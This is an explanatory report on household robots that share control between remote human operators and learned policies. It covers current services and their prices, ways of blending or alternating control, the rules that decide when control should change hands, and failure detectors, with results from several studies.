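# Household robots under mixed human and machine control: oversight and accountability

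## Household robots with remote operators

A household robot with a remote operator does chores in a private home. Software controls its movements part of the time, and the rest of the time a person in another building watches through its cameras and steers it. Companies began bringing these robots into customers' homes in 2026, mainly in and around San Francisco. The operator's share of the work ranges from a few seconds' help with a garment to driving the robot for a whole visit.

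### One load of laundry

Isaac 0, a robot from the startup Weave Robotics, only folds laundry. It stands on a fixed base and has cameras on its head and wrists. The owner leaves a heap of clean clothes on a table next to it, and the robot folds and stacks them in 30 to 90 minutes. When it has trouble with a garment or makes a mistake it cannot fix, a Weave specialist takes control remotely for 5 to 10 seconds to correct the problem, then gives control back, according to *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help* (Jungco, 2026). New Atlas reported in *This robot can fold your laundry* that the robot could fold T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops alone but needed help with trousers, underwear and pillowcases.

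In a hypothetical load of six T-shirts and a pair of trousers, a *learned policy* controls the robot as it folds the shirts. The policy is a neural network that turns camera images, the robot's state (such as the positions of its joints) and an instruction into movements. Instead of programming each step of a fold, engineers train the network on *demonstrations*, which are recordings of people doing the task, often by steering the robot itself, until it produces similar movements from similar images. In Figure's *Helix*, a policy for humanoid robots, a slower component handles high-level goals while a faster one issues motor commands 200 times a second.

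The robot then picks up the trousers, which have one leg inside out, and turns that leg over again and again. A *remote operator*, a person outside the home who sees through the robot's sensors and can command its movements, opens the camera view, uses the robot to pull the leg straight, and returns control to the policy. Controlling a robot from a distance is called *teleoperation*. While straightening the leg, the operator has *control authority*, the power to determine what the robot does at a given moment. A *handoff* is any change of control authority between operator and policy. It is called a *takeover* when control passes to the operator and a *hand-back* when it returns to the policy. The *intervention rate* is the number of takeovers per task, or per hour, of work that the policy was meant to do alone. This load of seven garments needed one takeover.

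An operator who takes over in the middle of a fold needs *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is present, understanding what it means and anticipating what comes next. *Network delay* makes this harder because the picture takes time to reach the operator and the command takes time to travel back. Suppose the round trip takes a fifth of a second (another invented figure). By the time a command arrives, a robot hand moving at half a metre a second is ten centimetres from where the operator saw it. A policy running on the robot at Helix's rate would have issued 40 commands in that time. If the connection drops altogether, nobody has valid control, and the robot should enter a *safe hold*. Stopping may be enough for an arm above a table, but a two-legged robot holding a glass also has to keep its balance and its grip.

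Some systems use *blending* instead of switching cleanly from one controller to the other. Software combines the operator's command and the policy's command into one movement, so the hand goes partly where each would have sent it. If a seam tears, the provider needs a *control log* to find out why. This is a time-stamped record of who had control authority, what each side commanded and what the robot did.

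### Why companies keep a person involved

Remote help for cleaning robots predates current products. *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (MIT Technology Review, 2009) described Readybot, a prototype that called a human supervisor over a broadband connection when it met a tricky job, such as opening a cabinet door. The supervisor picked or adjusted one of several pieces of prepared code. Today's robots rely on learned policies instead, but homes are still hard for them because no two have the same objects in the same places.

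The robotics company Physical Intelligence wrote in *π0.5* (2025) that the biggest challenge in its field is getting even a simple task right in a new setting or with new objects. *RDT2*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, starts from the same problem, that most robot systems work well only in the settings and on the hardware they were trained on. The research group Epoch AI reviewed six household chores and judged laundry folding and tidying closest to real-world use. Robots had at least done those two in unfamiliar homes and with unfamiliar objects. For the other four, including cooking and kitchen cleaning, Epoch AI found that robots' ability to do this was essentially untested.

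Figure has since measured the difficulty. In September 2026 the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and set a newer policy, Helix 2.5, to make beds, fold towels and tidy toys in them. The policy had learned these chores elsewhere, so only the homes and the objects were new to it. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person, the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. The robot succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56 percent, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026). A policy with the same task data but without Figure's large-scale pretraining on human behaviour succeeded in 9 percent. Helix 2.5's success rate was 67 percent for beds, 62 percent for towels and 40 percent for toys, according to Hart's *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean* (2026).

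The toy result is better than a 40 percent success rate suggests, because each trial involved 13 to 15 toys and every one had to end up in the basket. If the robot had the same independent chance of putting away each of 14 toys, a 40 percent chance of clearing them all would mean about a 94 percent chance per toy, or slightly less than one failure per room on average. That assumption is crude, since a toy under a sofa is harder to reach than one on a rug, but the estimate explains much of the appeal of a remote operator. One short takeover per room might turn most of the failed runs into successful ones.

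Customers want the chore done now. Epoch AI estimated that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90 percent reliability would find a large market even at around $20,000, and 56 percent is well short of that. Alex Koch, chief executive of the San Francisco startup Tau Robotics, told ABC News that current AI cannot fully control a humanoid by itself (*San Francisco company offers cleaning service using humanoid robots*, 2026). Tau can still sell cleaning because human operators help control its robots.

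Human control does not make up for every weakness in a robot. Ken Goldberg, a robotics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that even picking objects up off the floor remains a challenge for robots, and that a useful house-cleaning humanoid would surprise him. Koch's examples of what works were vacuuming and wiping the kitchen counter. Road to VR observed in *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* that the humanoid NEO struggled with basic tasks in a filmed demonstration even under human control, partly because a consumer headset does not let the operator feel whether a surface is soft or fragile.

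The sessions also yield training data. Tau tells customers that the video from their homes "is the training data", KTVU reported in *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*. PYMNTS, in *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*, cited an estimate from Ali Ansari, who runs the data firm Micro1, that robotics companies spend more than $100 million a year buying such data.

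Tau's cleaning fees alone can hardly cover its expenses, which suggests that the recordings are valuable to the company. Tau charges $30 an hour and usually sends two robots, each with its own operator, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026). If the fee covers both robots, that leaves $15 per operator-hour, which also has to cover the minivan, maintenance and some share of the robots' price. The robots cost $50,000 each, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026).

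Companies have other ways to collect demonstrations. RDT2 reports more than 10,000 hours of them, gathered with a portable hand-held device. But recordings of people doing chores do not show where a particular robot gets stuck, as an operator's takeover does.

### How current services share the work

Weave's operators control Isaac 0, a stationary robot at a table, for seconds at a time. New Atlas also described a planned successor, called Isaac, that would move around the house, tidy up and make coffee. Taking over that robot would be different, since it might be partway through a doorway when the operator connects.

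1X, NEO's maker, plans longer sessions by appointment. Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promised in *NEO Home Robot* that the robot would open doors, fetch items and turn off lights from its first day. The owner schedules a "1X Expert" to guide NEO through any chore it does not know. Road to VR reported that the expert wears a Quest 3 virtual-reality headset and works from the owner's list of harder tasks, and that NEO does not handle very heavy, hot or sharp things. Bernt Børnich, 1X's chief executive, expected NEO to do most household tasks autonomously once it shipped, but it did none autonomously in the filmed demonstration. Appointments at least let the people at home know when somebody will be looking, which they cannot know with Isaac 0 because its corrections are unplanned.

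Tau's operators are employees at the company's San Francisco site. Each controls one robot for the whole visit and watches its live feed, while AI assists with balance and motor control. An intervention rate would not be a useful measure here, because the operator controls the robot throughout. The robots vacuum, wipe counters, empty bins and clear light clutter, but they do not climb ladders or touch medication or cash, and an adult has to stay home during the visit. The company hopes that its models will eventually work without an operator, though PYMNTS found no stated plan to phase operators out.

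Gatsby, another San Francisco startup, sends out humanoid robots that other companies build. On 14 May 2026, one cleaned the apartment of a customer Gatsby had picked at random from its waitlist. Accounts of who controlled the robot conflict. PYMNTS described the service as autonomous, with no live human operator. Fox News relayed Gatsby's statements that the robot had cleaned the whole apartment on its own and that remote operators can handle harder tasks. Gatsby (2026) did not claim autonomy in its press release. The founder, Frishberg (2026), listed "the ability to operate autonomously in a real home" as part of a platform the company is still building.

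Some of the confusion may come from Gatsby's assurance that no human cleaner was physically present, which is true of any teleoperated robot. Gatsby offers dishes, floors, surfaces, bed-making and laundry in a single visit. Doing all that unaided in an unfamiliar apartment would have far exceeded what Figure's Helix 2.5 managed on three chores four months later. It seems more likely that people helped, but none of these accounts is conclusive.

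A cleaning service in Shenzhen sends a professional cleaner into the home with the robot. According to Shenzhen Daily's *China's first domestic cleaning robot enters service in Shenzhen* (2026), the robot, from the company X Square, tidies shoes and toys, wipes surfaces and cleans the litter box. The cleaner talks to the client, does the deep disinfection and helps the robot fold the duvet. The article does not mention a remote operator. The cleaner can see the whole room without a camera or a network delay, but the service has to pay for a cleaner at every visit, and one person cannot help robots in several homes at once.

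### What had reached homes by December 2026

NEO is the least clear case. 1X took pre-orders for 10,000 of the robots within five days of the launch in October 2025. On 30 April 2026, 1X wrote in *NEO Factory* (2026) that the robots then leaving its California factory were going first to its own staff for testing in homes, and that customer deliveries would start that year. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) expected the robot to be in American homes at the end of 2026.

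Later reports disagree. In late October, the Russian magazine Компьютерра announced in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that humanoids had finally arrived in apartments, but its summary described NEO as "already on sale", not delivered. Two weeks later, Hart still described NEO as "targeting 2026 deliveries". Neither report is strong evidence. 1X has taken orders and built robots, but it remains unclear whether any paying customer had one by early December.

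The others are small working services. CBS News reported that Tau opened its pilot to 1,000 households, yet Koch told KTVU that the company had eight humanoids and used most of them for development. The newsletter The Rundown called Gatsby's operation a small pilot. The table gives the providers' own prices. The six-month minimum on NEO's rental comes from Merritt (2026), *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you*.

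| Service | Price | Status in early December 2026 | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave Isaac 0 | $7,999, or $450 a month | In customers' homes in the Bay Area since February, by Weave's account | Jungco; New Atlas |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month for at least six months | On pre-order; customer deliveries unconfirmed | Jang and colleagues; Merritt; 1X |
| Tau Robotics | $30 an hour | Visits to selected San Francisco households since late July | KTVU; Maxam |
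| Gatsby | $150 a visit | First visit on 14 May; San Francisco only | Gatsby; Fox News |
| X Square, Shenzhen | 74 yuan (about $10.70) for three hours | In service since at least March | Shenzhen Daily |

### The parties

The *provider* of each service is the company that supplies the robot, employs or hires the operators and updates the policy. Providers rarely make everything themselves. Tau designs its own cameras, claws and onboard computer, but mounts them on hardware built by Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer. Parts and models from suppliers can introduce faults. PYMNTS reported that in the week of Tau's launch, the US Federal Communications Commission barred new imports of Chinese-made humanoids over unpatched security vulnerabilities, but did not restrict robots already in the country. Gatsby plans to switch to whichever manufacturer's robot performs best, so it may know its robots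 less well than their manufacturers do.

The operator controls the robot in a home they may never have entered, with the equipment, training and workload that the provider chose. The *household* is everyone in that home, including the customer who accepted the terms of service and the children, guests and domestic workers who did not. Any of them may be standing next to the robot during a transfer of control.

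## Dividing control between the operator and the policy

There are five main ways to divide control of a household robot. Under full teleoperation, the operator commands every movement. Under alternating control, the operator and the policy take turns. Blending combines commands from both at once. Division by function gives each a different part of the job. For example, the person might move the arms while software keeps the robot balanced and limits its force. The operator can also give high-level commands, such as "fold the towel", and leave the movements to the policy. Weave's brief corrections are an example of alternating control, while Tau's operators steer robots that use AI to help them balance.

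### Full teleoperation and alternating control

Full teleoperation prevents mistakes by the policy, because the operator commands every movement. It needs a connection with little delay and an operator who concentrates for the whole visit. It also adds the mistakes people make when they work through a camera. In *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 13 people with varying experience steered a real robot arm by gamepad while watching a webcam picture. They succeeded in 34.5 percent of attempts at stacking cups and taking a pen out of a cup. An expert in the same room as the arm succeeded in every attempt at three other tasks. Skill, tasks and viewpoint all differed, so the gap does not measure the effect of the camera alone. Attribution is simplest under full teleoperation. If the arm knocks over a glass, the operator commanded the movement, even if a delayed picture led to the mistake.

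Alternating control takes up the operator's time only when the policy needs help, but takeovers can happen at any time and require a good connection. If the control log records the handoffs, each movement can be attributed to either the operator or the policy, except just after a handoff, when the arm may still be moving as the previous controller commanded.

This arrangement adds errors mostly through confusion about who has control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy*, Liang, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a two-armed system in which software could take over one arm while the operator kept the other. Only the operator or the software could command an arm at any one time. When the software took over, the operator's control handle moved and a notice appeared on the screen. Some participants concentrated so hard on the camera picture that they missed the notices, which led to minor conflicts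 over control.

### Division by function and high-level commands

Dividing control by function can give software a job that people do badly from a distance, such as setting an arm's stiffness. Stiffness is how strongly the arm pushes back when something moves it away from the commanded position. An operator wiping a vase might mistakenly aim 2 cm behind its surface. If the arm behaves like a simple spring, it presses on the vase with 6 newtons at a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre, and with 60 newtons at 3,000.

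In *Stiffness Copilot* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the operator commanded the hand's position while a learned policy set the arm's stiffness. The policy adjusted the stiffness 90 times a second using images from the wrist camera, making the arm soft in the directions where it met a hard surface and stiff in the others. Eighteen participants wiped a mark off a vase, put a peg in a hole and opened a cabinet door. On the vase, peak force averaged 59 newtons with the policy and 117 with an arm that was always stiff, and the success rates were 87 and 24 percent. An arm that was always soft kept the force on the vase as low as the policy did and opened the door more often (83 percent against 70), but it was slower at the door and the peg.

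A policy that sets the arm's stiffness can run on the robot, so it can still soften the arm during a network delay, although the operator's position commands will arrive late. Attributing responsibility for excessive force on an object such as a vase requires a record of both the policy's stiffness settings and the operator's commands, because the force is roughly the stiffness multiplied by the operator's position error. The force could be too high even if the stiffness and the error were each reasonable alone.

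High-level commands tolerate network delay best, since an instruction can arrive a second late without harm. But the policy can still make every mistake it would make alone. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked 17 novices to rearrange a table to match a picture, which involved opening a drawer, putting away a small load of groceries and standing a pen in a cup. When participants gave spoken instructions to π0.5, Physical Intelligence's policy, they completed 13.7 percent of the subtasks on average and kept running out of time. With a joystick and no policy, they completed 96.3 percent. Voice control took the least physical effort but caused the most frustration.

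Assistron combines several arrangements. The user speaks an instruction, the policy moves the hand to the object, and the user operates the joystick around the time the hand grips or releases it. Participants completed 91.3 percent of the subtasks this way and gave active input 56.5 percent of the time. An operator who gives high-level commands therefore also needs a way to correct the movement directly. The instruction comes from the operator and the movement from the policy, but a vague instruction can make attribution unclear. For example, "clear the table" does not specify what to do with a half-finished jigsaw.

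### Blending and its weight

The usual formula for blending is a weighted average:

u = a·u_human + (1 − a)·u_policy

Here u is the command the robot carries out, u_human is the operator's command, u_policy is the policy's command, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The operator has full control when a = 1, and the policy does when a = 0. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) points out that alternating control is the special case in which a takes only those two values.

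*Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) established the formula, though it puts the weight on the robot's side instead of the operator's. Engineers had been building machines that corrected an operator's imprecise movements since the 1960s, at first for handling radioactive material. Dragan and Srinivasa showed that the many methods developed since then all fit the formula, with different rules for the weight.

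One proposed rule gives the robot more weight as it becomes more confident about what the user wants. A simple measure of confidence is 1 − d/D, where d is the distance from the hand to the object the robot thinks the user is reaching for and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 cm, confidence is 0.75 when the hand is 10 cm from the object.

Dragan and Srinivasa tested a timid version, which never took full control, against an aggressive one, which took over once its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students used each version to grasp one of two objects. The aggressive version was faster on hard tasks when the robot had the right object, and slower when it had the wrong one. Overall, it was better only if the robot was wrong in fewer than 16 percent of cases. The study was very small, but the figure is a reason for caution with policies that still fail often in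 unfamiliar homes. In a journal paper the next year, *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013), they concluded that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is.

Blending can compensate for small errors on either side. For example, an operator's slightly crooked approach still ends in a good grasp if the policy pulls the hand towards the handle. But blending also demands more than the other arrangements. The operator has to anticipate what the policy will add, and when the network is delayed, the software averages the policy's current command with an operator command based on an old image. Because neither side commanded the resulting movement, attributing it requires a record of both commands and how they were weighted at each moment.

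### How an average hits a vase

In an invented example, a robot hand is reaching across a shelf with a vase in the way. The policy would steer it 10 cm to the left of the vase's centre, and the operator would steer it 10 cm to the right. Either route is safe, but an equal blend of the two, counting left as negative, puts the hand at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 10 = 0, which is the middle of the vase.

Changing the weight does not help much. The hand's sideways position is 20a − 10 cm. If the centres of the hand and the vase must stay at least 7 cm apart to avoid contact, the hand hits the vase for every value of a between 0.15 and 0.85. Outside that range, one side has nearly all the control, so blending is close to alternating control.

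Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, described this dilemma for wheelchairs and other shared vehicles. He proved that linear blending is in general not the best choice when either side has more than one plausible route. He attributes this to the software choosing a single best route before taking the operator's into account. He proposes that the software keep several safe routes available and choose one close to where the operator is heading. In the example, the software would find that passing on the right is also safe and help the operator do that.

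Trautman ran no experiments, but Song and colleagues have since tested a related method called Assistron. It treats the joystick command as evidence about the intended movement and looks for a movement that fits both that evidence and the range of movements that are plausible under the policy. On a drawer task, Assistron produced significantly shorter hand paths than linear blending. It works less well when the operator wants something outside the policy's range, and Song and colleagues suggest switching to plain teleoperation in such cases.

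Another option is to let the operator decide when the robot reaches a decision point, such as two ways round an obstacle. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (Oh, Toussaint and Mainprice, 2021) describes software trained to give the operator more authority at such points. The weight a would then rise towards 1 in front of the vase.

Neither remedy protects the vase from an operator who steers straight at it. Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) address this in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* by adding a safety filter after the blend. The filter limits how much closer the robot may move to the nearest obstacle in one step, and the limit falls to zero as the robot reaches a safety margin around the obstacle. If the limit were a tenth of the remaining distance to the margin, a hand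 5 cm outside the margin could move 5 mm closer in the next step, but a hand 1 cm outside could move only 1 mm. The software looks for the joint movement that best follows the blended command within that limit.

The filter reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. In a simulated shelf with tight gaps, the average number of collisions per run fell from 44 with no obstacle avoidance to 17 with the filter. Ten people then moved cubes around obstacles in virtual reality. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no blending, and adding the filter reduced them. Collisions were lowest with the filter and no blending. With so few participants, these are only trends, but they suggest that the filter did more for safety than blending.

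A household robot that blends commands probably needs both a filter and a way to choose between the operator and the policy when they conflict. The filter works one step at a time, so alone it might leave the hand hovering in front of a vase while the operator and the policy give opposing commands. It also cannot protect a vase the robot has not detected.

### SAPS: three rules for the weight

SAPS blends an operator's commands with those of a learned policy, again the pretrained vision-language-action model π0.5. Zhou and colleagues compared three rules for setting a, the weight given to the operator's commands. Under all three, the policy has full control (a = 0) when the operator is not using the controls.

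- Under the override rule, a is 1 whenever the operator gives a command.
- Under the equal blend, a is 0.5 whenever the operator gives a command.
- Under the agreement rule, a = 1/(1 + e^(6 cos θ)), where θ is the angle between the two commands. The operator's weight is about 0.002 when both sides push the same way, 0.5 when they push at right angles and 0.998 when they push in opposite directions.

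The gripper has its own rule because averaging "open" and "closed" could make the robot drop a glass. When the user opens or closes the gripper on the real arm, the policy cannot reverse that for five seconds.

Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules in simulation, and 13 of them also used the real arm. They did not know which rule was active. Workload is a score from 0 to 100 on a standard questionnaire.

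| Method | Success, simulation | Success, real arm | Time under human control, real arm | Workload, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 8.3% | 8.3% | 0% | n/a |
| Teleoperation | 44.0% | 34.5% | 100% | 53.8 |
| Override | 65.5% | 77.4% | 44.3% | 36.2 |
| Equal blend | 44.0% | 64.3% | 45.4% | 38.5 |
| Agreement rule | 75.0% | 67.2% | 43.0% | 41.2 |

On the real arm, people succeeded roughly twice as often with help from a policy that almost always failed alone. The equal blend gave no such benefit in simulation, probably because one task required the user to keep pushing against the policy, and equal and opposite commands cancel out. Override, a form of alternating control, had the highest success rate on the real arm. It was the first choice of 6 of the 13 participants there, and none of them put teleoperation first. Zhou and colleagues compared each rule only with teleoperation,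 so the order among the three rules is uncertain.

The agreement rule does not solve the vase problem. If the hand is 10 cm short of the vase and the operator and the policy steer diagonally past it, one to the left and one to the right, their commands are at right angles. The rule then gives each command half the weight, and the hand goes straight into the vase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this kind of failure. An operator who notices in time can back away by pulling directly against the policy, which gives the operator almost full control.

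The SAPS results are a limited guide for a household service, for two reasons. The delay between the controller and the real arm was only about 15 milliseconds, far shorter than it would be over many home connections. Professional operators will also have more practice than most of the participants had. In ten simulated tasks, an expert succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time with SAPS and 99 percent with teleoperation, but finished in 11 to 13 seconds with SAPS instead of 46. SAPS may therefore help skilled operators mostly by saving time and effort.

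### Intent-Informed MPC: weight from uncertainty

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) set the weight according to how uncertain the software's estimate of the operator's goal is. Their system has a list of objects with known positions and uses the operator's gaze and joystick movements to estimate the probability that each one is the target. It has no learned policy and uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again.

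The weight is the entropy of those probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, scaled to run from 0 to 1. With six equally likely objects, the entropy is 1 and the operator has full control. If one object has a probability of 90 percent and the other five have 2 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.27. The planner minimises the sum of two terms. The first is the squared distance to the operator's commanded position, multiplied by the entropy. The second is the sum of the squared distances to the objects, each multiplied by that object's probability and by one minus the entropy.

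With the study's settings, and ignoring limits on speed and obstacles, the solution is again the blending formula, where a is the entropy and the software's command is the probability-weighted average of the objects' positions. Averaging can therefore still go wrong. If two objects are equally likely and the system has ruled out the rest, the software gets 61 percent of the weight and pulls the hand towards the gap between them. In this design, a separate constraint protects a vase by keeping the hand a minimum distance from obstacles.

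Twenty participants used a game controller and a camera view to pick three items out of a container in a set order. Genua and colleagues compared their method with two others, A-MPC and B-MPC. A-MPC pulls the robot's hand towards all the objects according to distance. B-MPC is given the target in advance and leaves the operator in control until the hand is close to it.

| Average result | Intent-Informed MPC | A-MPC | B-MPC |
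|---|---|---|---|
| Time per item | 4.4 s | 24.7 s | 11.2 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 2.37 m | 0.84 m |
| "I felt I was in control of the robot" (out of 7) | 5.65 | 3.10 | 5.80 |

Participants' ratings of how in control they felt did not differ significantly between Intent-Informed MPC and B-MPC, although the software's average share of authority was 0.68 in the first and 0.23 in the second. People seem to tolerate a lot of assistance if it moves the robot where they want. Genua and colleagues did not test plain teleoperation, so the study cannot show whether participants would have felt more in control without any help.

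### Feeling in control

Other studies found that help can preserve or even increase the sense of control. Wang and colleagues' participants rated their control at 5.67 out of 7 when the policy set the arm's stiffness, 4.64 when the arm was always soft, and 4.29 when it was always stiff. Liang and colleagues assigned ten people to each of three conditions, which were manual control, help triggered by the geometry of the task, and help triggered by signs of frustration or fatigue. Average ratings for overall control were 5.8, 6.5 and 7.4 out of 10, respectively. These groups were small and contained different people, so the differences between them may be partly due to chance.

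But not everyone wants help. Participants in Song and colleagues' study found Assistron easier to use than the joystick but trusted it less. Guler and colleagues' ten participants were divided between preferring no assistance and preferring blending with the safety filter. Zhou and colleagues also tested SAPS with a man with quadriplegia who was very experienced at controlling robots. On the real arm, he was about 16 percent faster with SAPS and just as successful, yet he found plain teleoperation less work and ranked it first. Professional operators may be more like him than like the novices.

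Feeling in control is also poor evidence of being in control. Some of Dragan and Srinivasa's users followed the robot's motion without realising that it had taken over, because it was doing what they intended. An operator in that position could sincerely report making a movement that the policy had made.

### Choosing an arrangement

| Arrangement | Demands on network and operator | Errors it prevents | Errors it adds | Attribution |
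|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full teleoperation | Low delay and full attention throughout | The policy's mistakes | Slips from delay, fatigue or a poor view | Clear |
| Alternating control | A good connection and quick understanding at each takeover | Policy failures that someone catches in time | Confusion at handoffs | Clear if the log records handoffs |
| Blending | Low delay while the operator is steering; anticipating the policy | Small errors on either side | Unsafe averages; commands that cancel out | Difficult; needs both commands and the weight |
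| Division by function | Low delay for the operator's part only | Falls or excessive force, depending on the software's job | A bad combination of two reasonable choices | Fairly clear if the log records each part |
| High-level commands | Tolerates delay; little physical effort | Slips in steering by hand | The policy's mistakes; misunderstood instructions | Clear unless the instruction is vague |

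Full teleoperation suits chores the policy has not learned, if the connection is steady. High-level commands suit chores the policy already does reliably, and are the best choice when the connection is slow. Blending is most useful when the operator's controls are imprecise and the operator and policy are clearly heading for the same object by the same route. Division by function suits work that involves contact or balance. It can also run as a lower layer under any of the other methods, since a two-legged robot has to stay upright whoever is steering.

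Alternating control looks like the best default for a policy that does most of a chore and occasionally gets stuck, with lower-level software handling balance, force and collisions. The override rule in SAPS did at least as well on the real arm as the two blends, and it leaves much less doubt about whether the operator or the policy commanded a movement.

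## Deciding when control should change hands

Alternating control works well only if takeovers come at the right moments. An operator who takes over too late can't prevent an accident, such as a dropped glass. An unnecessary takeover interrupts a chore and lets someone look into a home without good reason.

### Four triggers

A handover can begin when an operator sees trouble, such as the robot turning a trouser leg over again and again. People can spot problems that no engineer anticipated. But this trigger works only while somebody is watching, and a provider saves little labour if each robot needs its own full-time observer.

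The robot can also ask for help. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026), a remote operator supervises a robot and can send it a waypoint, a position to head for. The robot learns from past interactions when an alert is likely to be useful, based on trends in its progress, such as stalling or recovering, and on the operator's expertise. It could therefore alert an expert to a stall but not alert a novice to the same one.

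A sensor rule triggers a switch in control when a measurement meets a fixed condition, such as the force on an arm passing a limit. Assistron uses this kind of rule to decide when the user should take over the gripper. Song and colleagues note that being close to an object is not enough to trigger the switch, because a hand can approach one without touching it.

Finally, control can change hands because of a schedule or a household request. NEO's owners are to book an expert in advance, and a parent might tell any robot to stop because a toddler has walked in. Neither case requires predicting whether the policy will fail. A request to stop should take effect at once, but a request for an operator can wait until one is free.

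Research on training robots has explored the first two triggers. In HG-DAgger (2019), short for human-gated dataset aggregation, a person watched a learned policy drive a car and took over when the situation looked unsafe. ThriftyDAgger (2021) instead had the robot request help when its situation was unfamiliar or its estimated chance of success was low. The thresholds depended on a limit on how often the robot could interrupt its supervisor.

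### When a takeover is worth the interruption

One simple rule is for the robot to ask for help when the expected cost of carrying on exceeds the expected cost of asking. Let p be the policy's chance of failing at the current subtask, q the operator's chance of failing after a takeover, Cf the cost of a failure, and Ci the cost of an interruption, including the operator's time and the delay to the chore. Under this rule, the robot asks for help when pCf > Ci + qCf.

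If the robot carries on, the expected cost is p·Cf. If it asks for help, the interruption costs Ci for certain, and possible failure by the operator adds q·Cf. Asking is cheaper when p·Cf > Ci + q·Cf. Dividing by Cf gives:

p > q + Ci/Cf

Suppose the robot is carrying a glass, with invented values of q = 0.02, Ci = 1 and Cf = 50. The threshold is 0.02 + 1/50 = 0.04, so the robot should ask once its chance of failing exceeds 4 percent. For a towel, Cf might be only 2, which raises the threshold to 0.52. A single alarm setting for every chore would therefore make the robot ask too often with towels or too rarely with glasses.

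Providers should measure q instead of assuming that it is small. In the SAPS study, for example, participants usually failed when they steered a real robot arm without help. A trained operator would do better, but a slow connection or a blocked camera could still make a takeover riskier than leaving the policy in control.

By the same reasoning, an operator should return control when q > p + Ci/Cf, assuming Ci is the same for a hand-back as for a takeover. In the glass example, control should stay where it is while p and q are within 0.02 of each other. This margin keeps control from switching back and forth when the estimates change slightly.

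### How a robot estimates that it needs help

The rule needs a value for p, which the robot cannot observe directly. Engineers can train several copies of a policy and use how much their commands differ as one clue, but running several large models at once is slow.

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs less computation to detect failures in vision-language-action models such as π0.5. These policies usually plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. VLA-FAIL compares the unused end of the old plan with the start of the new one. The two usually match when the robot is succeeding, while a failing policy keeps changing its plan. Because a single change of plan is normal, the detector averages the mismatch over time. It also gives more weight to mismatches during slow, precise movements.

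Another method is to generate many plans from the same image and measure how scattered they are. The size of the differences between plans is a misleading measure, since plans to pass a vase on the left and on the right differ greatly but can both be good. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses entropy, which stays fairly low if the plans form a few tight clusters and rises if they spread out.

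Unfamiliar input is a second clue. VLA-FAIL measures how far the policy's internal response to the current image lies outside the usual range of its responses to the training data. But unfamiliar input is not always dangerous. A new rug, for example, may make no difference to folding a shirt. A policy can also fail confidently in familiar surroundings, and Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can miss a robot that calmly stops working or ignores its instruction.

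The two detectors combine these signals differently. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either signal passes its threshold, while the detector that Römer and colleagues built requires both. Suppose each signal catches 80 percent of failures with 5 percent false alarms, and the two are independent. Requiring only one catches 96 percent of failures with 9.75 percent false alarms. Requiring both cuts false alarms to 0.25 percent but catches only 64 percent of failures. Real signals are not independent, but the trade-off is the same.

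A third approach is to predict failure directly. *SAFE* (2025) describes a small network that learns from successful and failed runs to convert a policy's internal features into a failure score. Failed runs at different tasks produced similar features, so the network could also be useful on tasks it had not seen. On new simulated tasks, the better of two versions had an average ROC-AUC of 78 percent, which means it would score a failed run above a successful one about 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Unlike VLA-FAIL and Römer and colleagues' detector, the method needs examples of failure, which are expensive to collect if they involve breaking things.

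### Miss and false-alarm rates

Each of these scores needs a threshold before it can trigger an alarm. A common method, conformal prediction, sets the threshold so that, for example, 95 percent of a set of successful runs score below it. New successful runs should then cause false alarms no more than about 5 percent of the time, but only if they resemble the runs used to set the threshold.

Seligmann and colleagues used this method with 20 successful runs per task, aiming for 5 percent with each of VLA-FAIL's two signals. They tested the detector on a real robot with π0.5 and a smaller policy, X-VLA, in about 80 runs per task and policy. In the table, the miss rate is the share of failed runs without an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm.

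| Task | π0.5: misses | π0.5: false alarms | X-VLA: misses | X-VLA: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 11% | 12% | 0% | 14% |
| Drawer | 31% | 33% | 4% | 7% |
| Mixer | 67% | 0% | 8% | 17% |
| Blocks | 18% | 14% | 48% | 0% |

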